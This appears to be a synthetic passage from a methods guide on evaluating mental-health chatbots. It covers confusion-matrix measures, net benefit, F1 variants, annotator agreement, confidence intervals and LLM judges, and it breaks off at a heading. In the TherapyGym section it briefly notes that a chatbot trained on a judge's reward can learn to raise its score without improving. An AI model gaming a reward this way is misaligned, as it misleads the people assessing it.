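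Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve expert disagreement and learn from it, and they have released their psychiatrists' individual ratings. Their argument is strongest where the disagreement reflects different views of good care. But keeping the full distribution of ratings also keeps mistakes, such as wrong clicks, which then look like opinions. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they couldn't separate mistakes from real disagreement in their own data. With only four raters, one wrong click turns a unanimous judgement into a 3–1 split.

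Even with a distribution of labels, somebody has to decide how much clinical objection is too much, because a chatbot must either send a message or not. A team could use adjudication to correct oversights and misunderstandings of the rubric, then keep the labels that still differ. This takes more work than counting votes, so it makes most sense for the small share of outputs where a mistake could hurt someone.

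## Which accuracy measures suit which task

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of outputs for which the system matched the ground-truth label, but it is easy to misread. In one stage of CaiTI's therapy exercise, a model scored 88% even though it missed most of the invalid replies. A program that called every reply valid would have gotten the same score.

### The two-by-two table

A yes-or-no decision can turn out in four ways, and a table with two rows and two columns holds all of them. At the first stage of CaiTI's exercise, recognising a negative thought, 15 of the therapists' 146 written replies were invalid. GPT-4 classified the 146 like this:

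| | Therapists: invalid | Therapists: valid |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4: invalid** | 14 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) |
| **GPT-4: valid** | 1 (false negative) | 126 (true negatives) |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a miss. Nie and colleagues report percentages, from which these counts can be calculated. An accuracy of 95.89% on 146 replies means that 140 were classified correctly and six incorrectly. A recall of 93.33% means that 14 of the 15 invalid replies were caught, so one of the six errors was a miss and the other five were false alarms.

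All the common measures come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | GPT-4, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all replies classified correctly | (14 + 126) ÷ 146 | 95.9% |
| Precision: share of flagged replies that are truly invalid | 14 ÷ (14 + 5) | 73.7% |
| Recall, or sensitivity: share of invalid replies flagged | 14 ÷ (14 + 1) | 93.3% |
| Specificity: share of valid replies left unflagged | 126 ÷ (126 + 5) | 96.2% |
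| F1: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 28 ÷ (28 + 5 + 1) | 82.4% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of recall and specificity | (93.3% + 96.2%) ÷ 2 | 94.8% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a system with terrible precision can't get a high F1 even if its recall is good. F1 ignores true negatives. Balanced accuracy counts them, but gives the 15 invalid replies as much weight in total as the 131 valid ones. A program that never flags anything always gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare the positive class is.

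The paper gives GPT-4's precision as 72.68%, probably a misprint for 73.68%. Two other figures also don't match the counts. GPT-4's precision at stage 2 should be 70.8%, not 72%, and GPT-3.5's recall at stage 3 should be 81.8%, not 82.35%. These discrepancies don't change which model did best, but they show why papers should print the counts, which take up no more room than the percentages.

### Naming the positive class

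Precision, recall and F1 can't be interpreted unless the evaluators say which label is positive. In CaiTI, the positive label is "invalid", because the Reasoner is meant to catch replies that need help. If "valid" were the positive label instead, GPT-4's precision at stage 1 would rise from 73.7% to 99.2%, even though its decisions would be the same.

Switching the positive class from "invalid" to "valid" raises F1 more for weaker models. At stage 2, where the user challenges the negative thought, Llama-2-7b has an F1 of 37% with "invalid" as the positive class and 94% with "valid". The 94% mostly reflects how many replies were valid. Nie and colleagues avoid ambiguity by stating in their tables that 1 stands for invalid, but many papers report an F1 without saying which class is positive.

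### Four models on the therapists' examples

The table gives the results for the first two stages as counts, with a program that never flags anything for comparison.

| | Stage 1: accuracy | Caught, of 15 | False alarms, of 131 | Stage 2: accuracy | Caught, of 17 | False alarms, of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 14 | 5 | 95.2% | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.2% | 10 | 2 | 94.5% | 10 | 1 |
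| Llama-2-13b | 67.8% | 14 | 46 | 91.1% | 13 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7b | 69.9% | 4 | 33 | 88.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Never flags | 89.7% | 0 | 0 | 88.4% | 0 | 0 |

At stage 2, Llama-2-7b caught five invalid replies but wrongly flagged five valid ones, so its accuracy was 88.36%, the same as if it had flagged nothing. Its recall of 29% is far more informative because it shows that the model missed most of the invalid replies.

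The two GPT models also differ in a way that accuracy doesn't show. At stage 2 they classified 139 and 138 replies correctly, but GPT-4 caught all 17 invalid replies and GPT-3.5 missed seven. At stage 1, Llama-2-7b is slightly more accurate than Llama-2-13b, although it missed 11 of the 15 invalid replies and Llama-2-13b missed only one. Llama-2-13b isn't usable either, because it would have sent needless corrections to about a third of the people who had answered properly.

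At stage 3, reframing the thought, 33 of the 146 replies were invalid, and most of the models did better. GPT-4 flagged 32 of the 33 invalid replies and no valid ones. GPT-3.5 also flagged no valid replies but missed six invalid ones.

### Validity and risk decisions

Evaluators need both recall and precision for a yes-or-no decision, because either is easy to raise alone. A chatbot can get perfect recall by flagging everything, and it will usually get perfect precision if it flags only the most blatant case.

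Specificity is a poor substitute for precision or recall when positives are uncommon. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, one of which tried to detect post-traumatic stress disorder in the written accounts of 1,295 women who had recently given birth. ChatGPT, given no examples, had a specificity of 0.99 but a sensitivity (recall) of 0.20, so it missed four out of five women with the disorder. A classifier trained on numerical representations of the texts had a lower specificity, 0.75, but its sensitivity of 0.85 made it the better choice for screening.

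#### What a miss costs

The best balance of recall and precision depends on how bad each kind of error is. At stage 1, if a miss is as bad as five false alarms, GPT-4's errors are together as bad as 10 false alarms and GPT-3.5's are as bad as 27. If a false alarm is instead as bad as five misses, GPT-3.5 does better, because its errors are as bad as 15 misses and GPT-4's are as bad as 26. Even then, GPT-3.5 does no better than never flagging at all.

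Nie and colleagues consider false alarms acceptable in CaiTI, since the user only gets some extra help with the answer. That seems right for one false alarm, but several in a row end the exercise, which could discourage someone who had done everything asked of them.

When a system outputs a probability, the costs determine the threshold at which it should flag a case:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

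If missing a user at risk is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag anyone with at least a 10% chance of being at risk. Clinicians and whoever runs the service have to choose this ratio, preferably before they see any results. CaiTI's Reasoners output only a 0 or a 1, so they have no threshold to adjust. A developer who wanted a more cautious system would have to rewrite the instructions, have the model output a graded score, or run it several times and flag the user if any run does.

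*Net benefit* turns the same reasoning into a score:

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

N is the number of cases. In an example with 1,000 users, 50 of them at risk, a threshold of 10% means that each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as correctly flagging an at-risk user.

| | Caught, of 50 | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
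| Program A | 40 | 150 | 84% | 0.33 | 0.023 |
| Program B | 20 | 10 | 96% | 0.50 | 0.019 |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Flags everyone | 50 | 950 | 5% | 0.10 | −0.056 |

Program B scores higher on accuracy and F1, even though it misses 30 of the 50 people at risk. Program A scores higher on net benefit, which here counts a miss as much worse than a false alarm because the service has decided that it is. A's score of 0.023 is equivalent to catching 23 at-risk people per 1,000 with no false alarms.

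*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures and objects to accuracy and F1 because both are "improper" at most clinically relevant thresholds, meaning that a worse model can get a better score. The paper recommends net benefit, a check that predicted probabilities match how often the event happens, and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The probability check and AUROC need a probability or a score from the system. If the system only answers yes or no, the table of counts and a stated cost ratio are enough.

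### Many categories: distorted thinking

Classifying the distorted thinking in a message means choosing among ten or more types, and a single score can hide a type that the system never gets right. Evaluators can treat each type as a yes-or-no question ("Is this catastrophising?") and calculate an F1 for each. *Macro F1* is the plain average of these scores, and *weighted F1* is an average that gives common types more weight. *Micro F1* is calculated from the pooled decisions for all types, and equals accuracy when every message has exactly one true and one predicted label.

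If 80 of 100 messages contain catastrophising, 15 mind reading and 5 labelling, a program that always answers "catastrophising" has an F1 of 0.89 for catastrophising and 0 for the other two. Its micro F1 is 0.80, its weighted F1 is 0.71 and its macro F1 is 0.30, so only the macro score fairly reflects how little the program can do.

*A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and found that papers often overlook the difference between these versions of F1. The studies also used such different lists of distortions and units of text that the survey did not pool their results. It recommends reporting the score for each type of distortion, along with clearly labelled macro and weighted F1.

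Scores for each category need enough cases in each category. Nie and colleagues report overall accuracy of around 95% for the GPT models in CaiTI's Response Analyzer, but the test set had only about 19 replies for each of the 37 areas, or about six for each combination of area and score. A model could misclassify every reply about self-harm and still place 97% of all replies in the right area, and six replies are too few to show whether it handles serious replies about self-harm.

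Messages often contain more than one distortion. In the dataset described in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), experts gave 15,092 distortion labels to 8,614 passages. Scoring each type separately gives a chatbot partial credit when it identifies only some of the distortions in a message.

#### Reading CBT-LLM's scores

In *CBT-LLM*, Na (2024) trained a Chinese language model to answer questions in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy. GPT-3.5 wrote the training answers, using a prompt that told it to look for distorted thinking in each question. Professional psychotherapists labelled 500 random samples to check how well it did this. Against their labels, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 0.69, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.65. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the three scores make a useful worked example.

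Na doesn't give the precision, or say whether the task was to detect any distortion or to name the type. If it was detection, precision follows from the other figures:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.65 × 0.93 ÷ 1.21 = 0.50

Half the flags were wrong. The reported figures fit only if the 500 samples included about 155 distorted ones, with about 144 caught, 11 missed and 144 false alarms. Accuracy was 69%, the same as if nothing had ever been flagged, which would have been right on 345 of the 500.

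The counts imply that GPT-3.5 flagged 58% of the sample. It flagged 54% of the full dataset, which is close enough to suggest that the task was indeed detection. Na calls the accuracy commendable but also notes that the scores indicate false positives. Balanced accuracy is a better measure of the prompt's value than accuracy here. It comes to about 0.76, well above the 0.50 for never flagging, so the prompt was of some use.

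#### When annotators agree a third of the time

Much of the research on distorted thinking uses one set of messages from people seeking a therapist's advice, the set that Sharma and colleagues later relabelled with GPT-4. *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions* (Shreevastava and Foltz, 2021) describes how annotators labelled 3,000 of these messages, giving each either its dominant distortion, chosen from ten types, or "no distortion". Two annotators both labelled about 730 of the messages, and they chose the same specific type 33.7% of the time, or about 40% when a second-choice label could also count as a match.

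The annotators agreed 61% of the time on whether a message was distorted at all. But they marked 39% of the full collection as undistorted, and two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 52% of messages. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, would be only about 0.18.

The best program that Shreevastava and Foltz trained to detect distortion had an F1 of 0.79, and none exceeded a weighted F1 of 0.30 for naming the type. The paper doesn't specify which kind of F1 the 0.79 is. If it is the F1 for the "distorted" class, the program had learned very little, because labelling every message distorted would score 0.76. If it is a weighted F1, the result is respectable, because random guessing in proportion to the class shares would score 0.52. Sharma and colleagues show that this baseline equals the sum of the squared class shares, here 0.39² + 0.61².

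They correct F1 for this baseline, as kappa corrects agreement for chance, to put scores from different datasets on one scale. With the human labels, the correction lowers their own model's weighted F1 from 0.77 to 0.52 for detection and from 0.38 to 0.26 for type. Models trained and tested on GPT-4's labels still scored higher after the correction, at 0.57 for detection and 0.44 for type. This shows that GPT-4's labels were easier to predict, but they weren't necessarily correct.

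#### Is agreement a ceiling?

The annotators' 34% agreement is not strictly an upper limit on what a program can score, although Shreevastava and Foltz suggest that it is, and this belief is common.

Suppose half of all clinicians would classify a message as overgeneralisation, 30% as labelling and 20% as fortune telling. Two clinicians picked at random would agree 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A program that answers "overgeneralisation" would match a random clinician 50% of the time. This is higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other because the program always gives the most common answer.

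Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators who applied the same underlying rule. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against each annotator, while the annotators reached 0.58 against each other. When the researchers withheld enough of the information that the annotators used, the model's F1 fell below the annotators'. Agreement and model performance were still correlated across simulations, at 0.48.

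If annotators are interchangeable and label independently, a program's expected accuracy against one annotator's labels can exceed their agreement rate, but not the square root of that rate. For 33.7% agreement, the limit is 58%. A program could exceed it only if the annotators weren't interchangeable, for example if one person labelled most of the messages and the program learned that person's habits.

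Scores on this dataset have stayed low. In *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025) reached a macro F1 of 0.38 with a model that looks for telltale phrases, and the F1 for individual types ranged from 0 to 0.57. Of three small open LLMs, the best scored 0.37 and the worst 0.12, about the same as a program that labels every message with every distortion. Larger current models might score higher, but probably not enormously higher.

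Kolonin and Arinicheva argue that 0.38 is near the limit for programs trained on these labels. A later version of their model, edited by hand, scored 0.58, which they present as exceeding that limit. However, they built it from earlier models that had trained on some of the test messages, so the comparison isn't fair. They also found the sentence "I couldn't handle the workload, I'm bad at my job" twice in a partly synthetic version of the dataset, labelled once as overgeneralisation and once as labelling, so a program that gives the same answer both times must get one wrong.

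#### Separating clear cases from disputed ones

A low score on such labels could come from a bad program or from labels that nobody could predict, and a developer can't tell which from the overall score. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose scoring clear and disputed cases separately. They model an expert as a biased coin. If 60% of experts choose the majority label for a case, another expert has a 60% chance of choosing it too. An expert's expected accuracy on such cases is therefore 60%, not far above random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

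They tested this on 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists, using three other radiologists as the experts under test. On average, the three were right 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous and 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

When spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 in the unanimous cases, more than 22 points above the AI models Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. In the three-to-two cases, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' score of about 0.76. Combining the two groups of cases would make the models seem closer to expert level than they were.

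The same could easily happen with distorted thinking. Sage and colleagues cite a study of patients' text messages in which human annotators had an F1 of 0.63 against each other for detecting any distortion, and a fine-tuned model had 0.62. This might mean that the model was as good as the annotators, or that the labels were too noisy to show that it was worse. Splitting the results by annotator agreement would help to decide between these explanations, but it requires several labels per message, which most messages in the Shreevastava and Foltz collection don't seem to have.

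### Ordered levels of risk

For ordered categories, the simplest measure that reflects the size of each mistake is the *mean absolute error*, the average number of levels between the system's answer and the ground truth. If two programs each rate 100 messages on a four-level scale of suicide risk, both might get 90 right but differ in how far off their ten mistakes are. If the first program's mistakes are each one level off and the second's are each three levels off, their mean absolute errors are 0.10 and 0.30. Squaring the distances before averaging widens the gap to 0.10 and 0.90. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, can also give larger mistakes more weight.

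These measures treat rating someone too high the same as rating them too low. That is hard to defend in risk assessment, so evaluators should also report how often the system rated someone too low, and by how much. The measures also treat every step on the scale as equal, although the step from suicidal thoughts to a plan may matter more than the one before it. Clinicians can fix both problems by setting a penalty for each possible confusion, but the score then depends on the penalties they choose, so they need to publish them.

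It also helps to reduce the scale to the decision it controls. CaiTI asks a follow-up question only after a score of 2, so the recall that matters is the share of true 2s that the Response Analyzer scored as 2. Nie and colleagues report plain accuracy on the written examples, 54% for Llama-2-13b, but add that the Llama models had trouble recognising replies that needed no further attention. This suggests that the models were too cautious, which is much less worrying than missing people who need help. Plain accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

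### Free text

Papers often report an "accuracy" for free text too, meaning the share of messages that clinicians found acceptable. A Guide writing a message isn't sorting cases into positive and negative, so there are no true negatives and no list of cases it should have caught. Evaluators therefore can't calculate recall or specificity for its messages. A separate filter that screens messages before they reach the user does make yes-or-no decisions, so evaluators can calculate its recall in the normal way.

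Here are the shares of acceptable messages from CaiTI's Guides on the therapists' invalid replies:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 of 15 | 16 of 17 | 30 of 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 of 15 | 17 of 17 | 32 of 33 |
| Llama-2-13b | 11 of 15 | 16 of 17 | 33 of 33 |
| Llama-2-7b | 11 of 15 | 17 of 17 | 31 of 33 |

At stage 2, Llama-2-7b beat GPT-4 by only one message. The therapists' comments are more useful than this ranking. They noted that GPT-4 sometimes over-interpreted the user's feelings. The Llama Guides did badly in the follow-up conversations, usually because they started asking about an irrelevant answer, a problem that a developer would fix in a completely different way.

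So the share of acceptable messages should come with a breakdown by type of fault, and by severity too, which yes-or-no labels don't record.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count acceptable messages or fault-free sessions. Users experience whole sessions, and a high score per message can hide how many sessions contain a fault. If 97% of messages are acceptable and faults occur at random, only 54% of 20-message sessions would be free of faults.

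### Confidence intervals

GPT-4 caught 14 of the 15 invalid replies at stage 1, but it might have missed two or three in another 15 of the same kind. A *95% confidence interval* gives the range of true recalls that fit the result reasonably well. The method for calculating it would give a range containing the true recall in about 95% of repeated tests.

The textbook formula for a proportion p from n cases is:

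p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 15 runs from 81% to 106%, but a proportion can't exceed 100%. For GPT-4's 17 out of 17 at stage 2, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 17 replies leave no uncertainty. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which works well only with plenty of data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases, and one of its examples is a benchmark of only 20 questions. The Wilson interval, an older alternative, is much more reliable in small samples. It runs from 70% to 99% for 14 out of 15, and from 82% to 100% for 17 out of 17.

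The interval for GPT-4's accuracy at stage 1 is much narrower, 91% to 98%, because accuracy uses all 146 replies and recall uses only the 15 invalid ones. A large test can therefore still give an imprecise estimate of how often the model misses invalid replies, the errors that matter most. To estimate a recall of about 93% to within five percentage points, the therapists would have needed around 100 invalid replies. At stage 1's rate of one invalid reply in ten, they would have had to write about 1,000 replies.

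When two models classify the same replies, evaluators should compare them on the replies that only one model got right, not just check whether their intervals overlap. Among the invalid replies at stage 2, there were seven of these, and GPT-4 got them all right. If the two models were equally good at catching invalid replies, a split that lopsided would occur less than 2% of the time. The evidence from stage 1 is weaker. GPT-4 caught 14 invalid replies and GPT-3.5 caught 10, but equally good models would produce a gap like this 13% of the time, or 22% if GPT-3.5 caught the one reply that GPT-4 missed.

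A correct confidence interval accounts only for chance in which replies were included in the test. It doesn't account for labeling errors, or for differences between replies written for the test and those of real users.

### Why one user's replies aren't separate cases

All these formulas assume that cases are independent, but replies from the same person aren't. A user who always answers in two words may trigger the same mistake every evening for two weeks. Distorted thoughts also cluster over the course of a conversation, according to *Identifying Distorted Thinking in Patient-Therapist Text Message Exchanges*, whose models use this pattern to predict them better.

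A standard formula shows how much information the clustering costs:

effective number of cases = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of replies per user, and r measures how alike one user's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different users) to 1 (identical). If 20 users send 100 replies each, roughly the scale of the follow-up replies in CaiTI's user study, and r is only 0.05, the 2,000 replies give about as much information as 336 independent ones. An accuracy of 97% would then have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way, instead of 0.7. The margin is wider still when a few users supply most of the replies.

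Written test sets have the same problem in a milder form. CaiTI's three stages use the same 146 situations, and GPT-4 saw the replies from earlier stages when it judged later ones, so combining the stages doesn't give 438 independent cases. Running a model several times on each question also creates clusters. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, a model's results can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Citing *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), it adds that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated answers to the same question.

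A practical remedy is to resample people instead of replies:

1. Draw users at random from the study, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original group.
2. Include all the replies of each user drawn, and calculate the recall or accuracy.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

This *cluster bootstrap* is only rough with 20 users, because one unusual person can shift the result a lot. Recruiting more people would help much more than collecting more replies from the same 20.

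Developers also need to know who wrote each message when they divide data into training and test sets. If one person's messages are in both sets, a model can score well by recognising that person's way of writing. Kolonin and Arinicheva couldn't rule this out for the distorted-thinking messages, because the dataset doesn't record which client wrote each one. ChatGPT wrote all 2,000 synthetic texts in the larger version, so they in effect share one author, which may partly explain why the phrase-based model's macro F1 was 0.85 on that version and 0.38 on the real messages.

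## Using a language model to apply the clinicians' standard

Clinicians can't read everything a modern evaluation produces. *K-Bench* tested 125 chatbot configurations on 200 simulated patients each, for a total of 25,000 conversations. The clinicians who rated sessions for Kuhlmeier and colleagues took about 20 minutes per conversation. At that pace, one person would need more than 8,000 hours to rate all 25,000. *K-Bench* had clinicians rate 151 transcripts instead. For the full set, it used an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to rate chatbot outputs in place of a human rater.

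Evaluators then use the clinicians' labels instead to check whether the judge applies the clinicians' standard. This check matters because a consistent error by the judge affects thousands of labels, far more than a careless clinician would get wrong.

### From a labelled sample to the full set

The language model judge starts with the same rubric as the clinicians. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard form for scoring a CBT therapist on 11 skills, each from 0 to 6. They gave their judge the scoring guide, four yes-or-no safety questions and sample sentences for each skill.

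Some teams ask the judge only for simple observations. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, an LLM records whether a reply commits to a diagnosis and whether it asks for specific information. A fixed rule then turns these observations into a label, so anyone who disputes the label can see which observation was wrong.

Next, the team tests the judge on cases that played no part in writing its instructions. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, asked 41 LLMs which treatments they would recommend in 19 fictional cases and collected 35,055 replies. The judge had to list every treatment in a reply and decide whether the reply recommended or advised against it. The researchers tried four models as judges, chose GPT-5.6 Luna for its accuracy and cost, revised its instructions over several rounds and then froze them. Pairs of coders from the study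 team independently labelled 300 other replies. The researchers used the first 100 to improve the coders' guide and compared the judge with the coders on the remaining 200 only once. If a team keeps checking the results and adjusting the instructions, the judge will fit those particular cases, and its score will overstate how well it does on new ones.

*K-Bench* used its 151 transcripts for both calibration and validation. If the team adjusted the judge's instructions on those transcripts, agreement on new conversations would probably be somewhat lower.

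Even a careful check of the judge covers only the kind of text in the sample. Huang and colleagues then trained a chatbot with the judge's scores as the reward, and a chatbot trained this way can learn to score higher with the judge without getting any better. So they asked experts to rate the trained chatbot too, and the experts also found that it had improved. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 in the experts' ratings and from 0.16 to 0.59 in the judge's.

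### What to compare the judge with

A judge that matches clinicians 80% of the time is excellent if they match each other 75% of the time, and poor if they match each other 95% of the time. Evaluators therefore put the two figures side by side for each dimension, as in these results from *K-Bench*:

| | Clinician with clinician | Judge with clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of suicide risk | 65.7% | 77.5% |
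| Severity of self-harm risk | 83.9% | 86.8% |
| Exploring the risk | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| Clinical judgement | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| All seven scored dimensions (severity not included) | 89.4% | 94.2% |

The overall figure of 94.2% is weak evidence of how well the judge grades suicide risk. The perfect result for clinical judgement is also weak evidence of the judge's skill, because chatbots averaged 99.8 out of 100 on that dimension and a judge that always gave full marks would probably have done almost as well.

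The judge scores higher than the clinicians in every row, but it was compared with their consensus, while they were compared with each other. A consensus contains fewer individual slips than one clinician's ratings, so it is easier to match. Suppose every item were a yes-or-no question and the clinicians made their mistakes independently. Pairs would agree 89.4% of the time if each clinician were right 94.4% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 99.1% of the time, and an equally accurate fourth clinician would match that majority 93.6% of the time, about as often as the judge did (94.2%). That is a good result for the judge, but it doesn't make it better than a clinician, although *K-Bench* concludes that it applied the rubric more consistently than the clinicians did. The judge in VERA-MH had the same advantage, scoring 0.81 against a consensus while the clinicians scored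 0.77 with each other.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes the comparison fair by leaving out one person at a time. If three clinicians rated every reply, evaluators set aside the first and check whether the judge or that clinician better matches the other two. They repeat this for each clinician, giving the judge some allowance because it is cheaper, and accept it if it beats at least half of them. The test needs the same people to rate every reply, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) allows the panel to vary from reply to reply. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether the panel's agreement gets meaningfully worse. About 100 items are often enough.

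Counting the judge as correct when it agrees with any one rater is a much weaker practice. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), two medically trained annotators and an LLM judge rated 88 conversations. On the accuracy of the evidence, the annotators agreed with each other 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with one annotator 65% of the time and the other 63%. The judge agreed with at least one of them 81% of the time, mostly because it had two chances to match whenever they disagreed.

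The same judge also rated 69% of the conversations "strong", compared with 48% after the annotators' disagreements were settled. So a judge can agree with each rater as well as the raters agree with each other and still greatly overstate how well the chatbot performs.

### Why a lenient judge can have a perfect correlation

A correlation doesn't reveal leniency like that of the LLMs McBain and colleagues tested. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which human experts rate the empathy of replies from five sources at 2.1, 2.8, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.1, and an LLM judge rates each 0.8 higher. The correlation is 1, but if a developer accepted only sources that score at least 4, one would pass on the experts' ratings and three on the judge's.

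Two versions of the intraclass correlation (ICC) separate these questions. The *consistency* version ignores a constant difference between raters and equals 1.00 here, while the *absolute agreement* version counts that difference and is about 0.65.

Badawi and colleagues used both versions in MentalAlign-70k, a benchmark for testing judges. Three experts with psychiatric training rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, giving 70,000 ratings. Nine of the ten replies to each message came from LLMs and one from a person. Four LLMs, all now outdated, judged the same replies. The table gives the range across the four judges. A positive bias means a judge gave higher ratings than the experts.

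| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
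| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges ranked the chatbots reliably on guidance and informativeness. They also ranked the chatbots well on empathy but overrated nearly everything, which a developer could correct by subtracting the bias. They did worst on safety. Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance may need expertise that the judges lacked. The small differences between the LLMs probably contributed too, since the experts gave every LLM an average safety score between 4.46 and 4.96.

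These ICCs describe rankings of chatbots rather than of individual replies, because Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICCs. Each ICC therefore rests on only nine averages, and some are very uncertain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's consistency on empathy, 0.91, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96. Averaging also cancels out mistakes about single replies. On understanding, Claude's average bias was only 0.03 points, but its mean squared error was 1.08, so its score for a given reply was typically about a point away from the experts'. A judge like that could help to choose between chatbots but shouldn't be used to decide whether to block a particular message.

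Ranking sources in the same order as clinicians can be weak evidence that an LLM judge is reliable when there are few sources to rank. In *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven mental-health professionals gave GPT-5.2's replies an average overall score of 5.30, while an LLM judge gave them 6.65. The paper still treats the judge as reliable for ranking, because both the judge and the professionals preferred GPT-5.2 to the original human therapists. But with only those two sources to rank, a random guess would have matched the professionals' order half the time.

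### Harms that the judges missed

Leniency matters most when it hides harmful replies. In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 100 licensed or professionally trained mental-health practitioners rated answers to 100 real questions from an online counselling forum. Each question had one answer each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus the most popular answer by a therapist on the forum. Every practitioner rated all four answers to five questions, without knowing who had written them or that some came from LLMs. Five practitioners rated each of the 400 answers on six dimensions, giving 2,000 evaluations.

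| | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Factual consistency (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Gave medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Forum therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |

Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the questions, ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy. These values are far higher than those for the psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues studied. The answers here differed more in quality, which makes agreement easier.

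The practitioners explained their ratings in writing, and Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the complaints about low-rated answers. The most common complaint about Llama's low-rated answers was that they overgeneralised or made assumptions (67%). For GPT-4 it was unhelpful feedback (49%), and for Gemini it was a lack of empathy (44%). Some medical advice also worried the practitioners, such as when GPT-4 named specific medications. All three models sometimes suggested therapy techniques, which the practitioners thought needed tailoring and supervision.

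When LLM judges rated the same answers with the same criteria, they often gave perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. They also gave every source the lowest possible toxicity score, including the forum therapists, whom the practitioners had rated 2.56. When asked in a further test to pick out problematic sentences, most judges found none of those that at least two practitioners had flagged as toxic or factually wrong. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a team can find out only by including harmful replies in its test.

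Li and colleagues also point out that every judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4 overall, while the practitioners did the opposite. The practitioners' averages for the two models were 3.26 and 3.28, so this is barely a disagreement. The missed sentences are much stronger evidence against the judges.

A judge can also flag too many problems. In *TherapyGym*, the judge caught 90% of the safety problems that experts had marked, on average across the categories with enough cases, but its average F1 was only 0.55, so many of its flags must have been false alarms. False alarms are tolerable if clinicians review the flags, but they make a safety score misleading if it is computed directly from the flags. Huang and colleagues also dropped two of the 11 therapy skills from the reward because the experts didn't agree well enough on them, which left the judge no settled standard to apply.

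### Subtracting each rater's average

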